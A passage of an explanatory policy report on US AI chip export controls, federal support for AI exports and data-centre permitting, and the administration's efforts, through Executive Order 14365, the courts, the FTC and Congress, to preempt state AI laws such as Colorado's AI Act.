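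BIS sent a draft replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The technology site 3DTested described the draft as a plan to make foreign buyers invest in the United States, and cited a US official who told Reuters that it was never more than an early draft.

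Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule by a special procedure.

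Commerce replied that the press release only announced the start of a rulemaking and told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. It relied on a court test under which agency action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. It also cited earlier cases in which GAO found that changes in enforcement were not covered, including a "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry.

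GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decision B-337935 of 12 May, accepted half of this. The planned rescission was not complete, so Congress had nothing yet to review. But the instruction not to enforce was a rule, because it applied to every exporter, had future effect and changed policy, and Commerce had named no further step that would make it provisional. GAO held that the court test decides when a private party can sue, not what Congress can review. It also distinguished the immigration policy, which had left people's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce had in practice suspended a whole set of licensing duties. GAO quoted Commerce's own claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with its argument that the change was internal.

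The decision did not restart enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress. Companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take with a rule that was legally in force.

Some reports in 2026 went further and said that non-enforcement had let the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy advanced chips. The regulations give that claim little support. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and in November 2026 it said this requirement was still in force. The confusion may have arisen because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph that contained older licence requirements for chips. Chinese companies could, however, lawfully rent chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again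 in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, Commerce also used export controls against a US AI developer, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, described this as part of what was in practice a licensing system, although the administration had said there was no licensing requirement.

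### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the new rule's Federal Register citation. Like the rule it replaced, the new rule is an interim final rule, and it is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) unusually attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

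The country quotas and the control on model weights are gone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the old rule's exception for companies that make or store chips and its worldwide jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology.

The main addition restricts the renting of chips. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Twelve million TPP is about 760 of the chips in the Brazilian example. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and an operator that already had such customers has 90 days to get one. BIS will judge applications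 case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops use. The control depends on where the customer is based, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Since May 2025, the Brazilian company could in practice have bought its 10,000 chips without a licence. It now needs one from the first chip, and there is no published quota. An American cloud company in Brazil needs no licence if the seller files reports. A Polish company has gained most from the change, because it no longer faces a quota or, ordinarily, a licence requirement.

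Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

### Selling the whole stack

The May 2025 press release had promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (90 FR 35393), which set out how to sell it to them. He gave Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and told it to invite proposals from consortia of companies.

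Each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package of chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for a particular use such as healthcare or farming. Its proposal must name the target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help the companies want.

Commerce chooses the priority packages in consultation with other departments. Those packages get priority access to federal finance, which a group under the Secretary of State coordinates. This finance includes loans and guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies. An executive order cannot appropriate funds, so the programme depends on what the lending agencies already have. Commerce opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies, in a request for information,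 how the packages and consortia should work.

The order requires every package to comply with export controls, which responds to the objection that a government trying to sell as many chips as possible will be less careful about where they end up. This condition was a modest safeguard while the main worldwide rule went unenforced, but it has required more since November 2026. In Malaysia or Brazil, a package can now avoid the new country licence if an American company owns and runs the chips, but not if they are handed to a local partner. The exemption therefore favours exports that leave American companies in control of the hardware, and somewhat disadvantages countries that want data centres of their own.

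### Permits and land for data centres

The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (90 FR 35385). It defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. A project running at 100 megawatts all year would use about 876 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Such a project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Power lines, gas turbines, nuclear equipment and chip factories that serve data centres can also qualify. The order's list of power sources favours plants that can run on demand and does not name wind or solar.

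The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions before approving them. Trump told agencies to use "categorical exclusions", which let them skip a full study for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, and to create new ones for qualifying projects. He also told them to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. A $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data centre would therefore not normally trigger a study, though a permit to build on federal land could still require one.

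Trump revoked Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, but kept its plan to offer federal land for private AI data centres. Biden had told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, where developers would pay the full costs and bring new clean power to match their demand. Trump's order, which includes land on military bases, drops the clean-power condition. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina from its own sites. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers reissued its standing permits for minor work in streams and wetlands, and added data centres to the permit for commercial buildings.

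Environmental objections centre on air pollution from gas turbines, water use, and the loss of the public's chance to comment when an agency skips an environmental study. The administration can answer that exclusions are lawful only where significant effects are unlikely, but the study would have examined whether a campus with its own gas plant meets that condition. Both sides may overestimate the order's effect, because many data centres are built on private land with private money and need little federal approval. Their builders wait mainly for local permits and a grid connection.

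Electricity prices are a harder problem for the administration, because faster permits bring new demand sooner. If a utility builds lines and power stations for data centres and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of the bill. Trump has responded by encouraging more generation, and in March 2026 large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary and state regulators set most retail rates, so its value to households depends largely on whether those regulators write its terms into data centres' rates.

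## Attempts to remove federal and state rules that hinder AI

In the AI Action Plan, the White House told its science office, OSTP, to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and to work with agencies on changing them. OSTP published that request in the Federal Register on 26 September 2025 (90 FR 46422). Eleven weeks later, in Executive Order 14365, Trump told officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that have them.

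### The search for federal barriers

OSTP argued that most federal rules were written before modern AI, on the assumption that a human makes decisions, explains them and is accountable for them. It sorted the resulting barriers into five categories.

| Category | The problem | Remedies OSTP suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes a human, though an AI system could often serve its purpose | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes |
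| Structural incompatibility | The law leaves no room for AI, for instance because a statute requires a human decision-maker | New legislation or a full revision of the rules |
| Lack of clarity | A rule may cover AI, but no guidance explains how | Guidance, standards, interpretive rules |
| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that stops federal workers from using it | None named |
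| Organisational factors | Agencies lack trained staff or do not know how much flexibility they have | None named |

A federal standard on car mirrors is an example of a mismatch. When OSTP made its request, 49 CFR 571.111 required passenger cars to have mirrors that show the driver the traffic behind. A car that steers itself with cameras and other sensors does not need mirrors, but it still has to detect that traffic. The regulator could therefore exempt the car from the mirror requirement and keep the purpose of the rule. If a statute required the mirrors and allowed no exemptions, only Congress could change the requirement.

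The request had drawn 793 comments by the 27 October deadline, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 submitted in response to the February request for the Action Plan. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, complained that old rules delay AI tools that could make government more efficient. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) warned that the fixed costs of legal review and paperwork fall hardest on small firms. It also argued that existing laws, which apply whatever technology a company uses, already deal with most harms from AI. The two arguments are in some tension, because if older laws are the reason AI needs few new ones, agencies have to be careful about which older laws they waive.

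OSTP can't amend another agency's regulations, and it wrote in the notice that it would not respond to individual comments, so it is hard to trace any later rule change to the request. In December 2025, Trump wrote that his administration had already been "updating existing Federal regulatory frameworks" to help AI, but he did not name a rule.

### What Executive Order 14365 requires

Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025, and the Federal Register printed it at 90 FR 58499. A leaked draft had criticised both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires frontier model developers to write and publish safety protocols, but the signed version names only Colorado's law.

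| Provision | Deadline | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April and filed a statement in a Minnesota case in August |
| Section 4: a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished on 22 June, with no sign of it since |
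| Section 5(a): a notice on conditions for broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished on 22 June |
| Section 5(b): a review of other grants | None | Agencies do not have to publish their conclusions |
| Section 6: a communications commission proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | No deadline running without the list |
| Section 7: a trade commission statement on deception | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July and not final by late November |
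| Section 8: a proposal for legislation | None | White House framework released on 20 March; no statute |

Much of the order depends on the Commerce list, which must include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Commerce can refer listed laws to the task force. States with listed laws are to lose access to the federal broadband programme's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. For other grants, agencies must consider whether they can require states either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign an agreement not to enforce one while receiving the money.

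Commerce almost certainly did not publish the list on 11 March, although AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) says it did and names laws on it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the list, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, wrote on 22 June that both the list and the broadband notice were still missing. 11 March was the order's deadline, so the wiki's editors may have recorded the expected publication as if it had happened.

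In section 8, Trump asked his advisers for a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own use and purchase of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law, and an agency can still count such a law against a state's grant application.

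### Why the order cannot override a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Federal law here includes the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes, and regulations that agencies issue under powers from Congress, but not a president's instructions to his own officials. The AI executive order directs officials to take steps that might lead to preemption later. It does not itself claim to preempt any state law, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI.

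A Commerce Department list of state laws would not by itself stop their enforcement. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), state laws already in effect remain fully enforceable unless a court intervenes, and winning an injunction could take months or years.

### Colorado's AI Act as a test of the legal routes

Colorado's legislature passed the act, SB 24-205, in 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. If a Denver employer used AI software to rank job applicants, for example, the act would have required both the developer and the employer to take "reasonable care" to protect applicants from "algorithmic discrimination", and to keep extensive records of how they did so. Trump wrote in the order that this might "force AI models to produce false results".

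The first legal route relies on the rule that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, which courts infer from Congress's power over that commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. State laws rarely break the rule unless they favour local businesses over those from other states, and Colorado's act gave developers in Denver and San Francisco the same duties.

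An older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), leaves challengers more room, because it allows a law to fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court used that test against an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. A challenger would have to persuade a judge that the burden of the act's paperwork far outweighs the act's benefit in preventing discrimination. Bullock thinks judges will leave that weighing to legislatures, and expects laws like Colorado's to survive.

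Conflict with existing federal law is a weak basis for preempting state AI laws for now, because there is little federal AI law for them to conflict with, and the administration's deregulation adds to the difficulty. Section 6 is an attempt to fill the gap with a federal disclosure standard, but the Communications Act gives the Federal Communications Commission power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but calls the idea of using that act "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

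Conditions on federal funding could work without any legal ruling. Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021, and by one estimate more than $21 billion of it will count as non-deployment funding. A state that lost its share could argue that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never mentioned AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that the Transportation Department had put on its grants to make states help enforce immigration law. But the broadband statute protects the government unusually well. It exempts funding decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court hearing a claim under the statute can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might get around those limits by arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, though Bullock considers the outcome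 uncertain.

The threat matters most to states that need the money. California and New York can afford to lose it, while a small rural state might drop an AI bill to avoid years of litigation. Bullock therefore thinks the funding section could affect state legislation more than any other part of the order. Without a list from Commerce, however, no state can become ineligible for broadband money under the order.

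### The theory that bias rules compel deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published at 91 FR 41638, proposes using that ban as a ground for preempting state law.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) sets out the argument for preemption. AI companies have led users to expect output that faithfully serves the users' own aims, so a company that secretly steers its model towards some other aim misleads them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with section 5 of the FTC Act and is preempted. Ordinary errors caused by technical limits, such as a chatbot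 inventing a fact, do not count as deception. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the steering prominently enough to change what users expect.

The exception for disclosure weakens the argument for preemption. The developer in the Denver example could obey both Colorado's act and section 5 by adjusting its rankings to avoid discrimination and plainly telling employers so. The act also covered only differences in treatment or impact that were "unlawful", so it could require an untrue output only where another valid law already did. The FTC's best reply is that a state law can be preempted for obstructing the purpose of a federal law, even when companies can comply with both. On that view, Colorado pushes developers to make changes that are hard to explain fully to users. No court has tested this argument, and Bullock knew of no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception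 power to override a state civil rights or consumer law.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories urged the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that section 5 can't displace state laws that Congress has not preempted. By the end of November the FTC had not adopted a final version. Even a final version would only state the agency's position. Companies could cite it in court, but it would not itself override Colorado's law.

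### The Justice Department in court

The Justice Department's first intervention relied on a different argument. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general over the act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department joined the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

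The Justice Department claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department saw as pressure to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The order allows such a claim because the task force may challenge laws that are "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment. But a win on this ground would not affect laws on safety reports or transparency, which do not sort people into groups.

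The court never ruled on the claim. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have hurried the legislature, but they were not the only pressure on it. Polis, a Democrat, had criticised the original act since signing it and had supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it.

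The FTC commissioners discussed Colorado's original AI act, but they also objected to its replacement because a developer might still be liable when its customers use a product in a discriminatory way. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) was therefore only partly right when it reported in July that the FTC was targeting rules Colorado had already repealed.

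The department was more cautious in a second xAI case, over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake sexual images of real people. In a statement of interest filed on 18 August, it argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law but took no position on whether to block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court at one stage sided with xAI and put the ban on hold. In September the trial judge refused for a second time to block the law, finding that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

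In November the department set up another AI task force with a different job, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Fifty regimes or one

In the order, Trump gave three reasons for a single national standard. He argued that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The first reason is the most persuasive, because a company with ten employees can't pay lawyers to follow every state legislature as a large developer can, even though both sell their software nationwide.

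The states answer that Congress has had years to set a standard without doing so. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court defended the right of voters and legislators to weigh costs and benefits for themselves and try "novel social and economic experiments". Many state officials would also welcome federal rules that protect people and do not simply override state law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

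The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on what they require and how much they differ. Bullock describes California's SB 53 as a light-touch law that asks for the kind of safety protocols every frontier developer already publishes, so a similar law elsewhere may add little expense. He has a much lower opinion of Colorado's original act, with its long list of required records. The administration could have used the Commerce evaluation to show which state laws impose serious costs. Without it, the case for preemption rests mostly on the number of states.

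### Proposals in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute but has so far declined to. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026, when it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the framework that section 8 had called for.

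Not all Republicans in Congress wanted a light standard. That same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn offered a draft with "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would also impose a duty of care on developers, require protections for children who use chatbots, and end Section 230, which generally shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

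In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

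On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The bill would therefore mostly restrict future laws like California's. Colorado could still regulate the Denver employer, and probably the developer too, since a duty to prevent discrimination falls outside all three areas.

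The House referred the bill to two committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will then control the House. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline based on "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. That would answer the state legislators' main objection, but companies could still face fifty different sets of rules above the minimum. Someone would also have to decide whether each state's law was more protective than the federal one.
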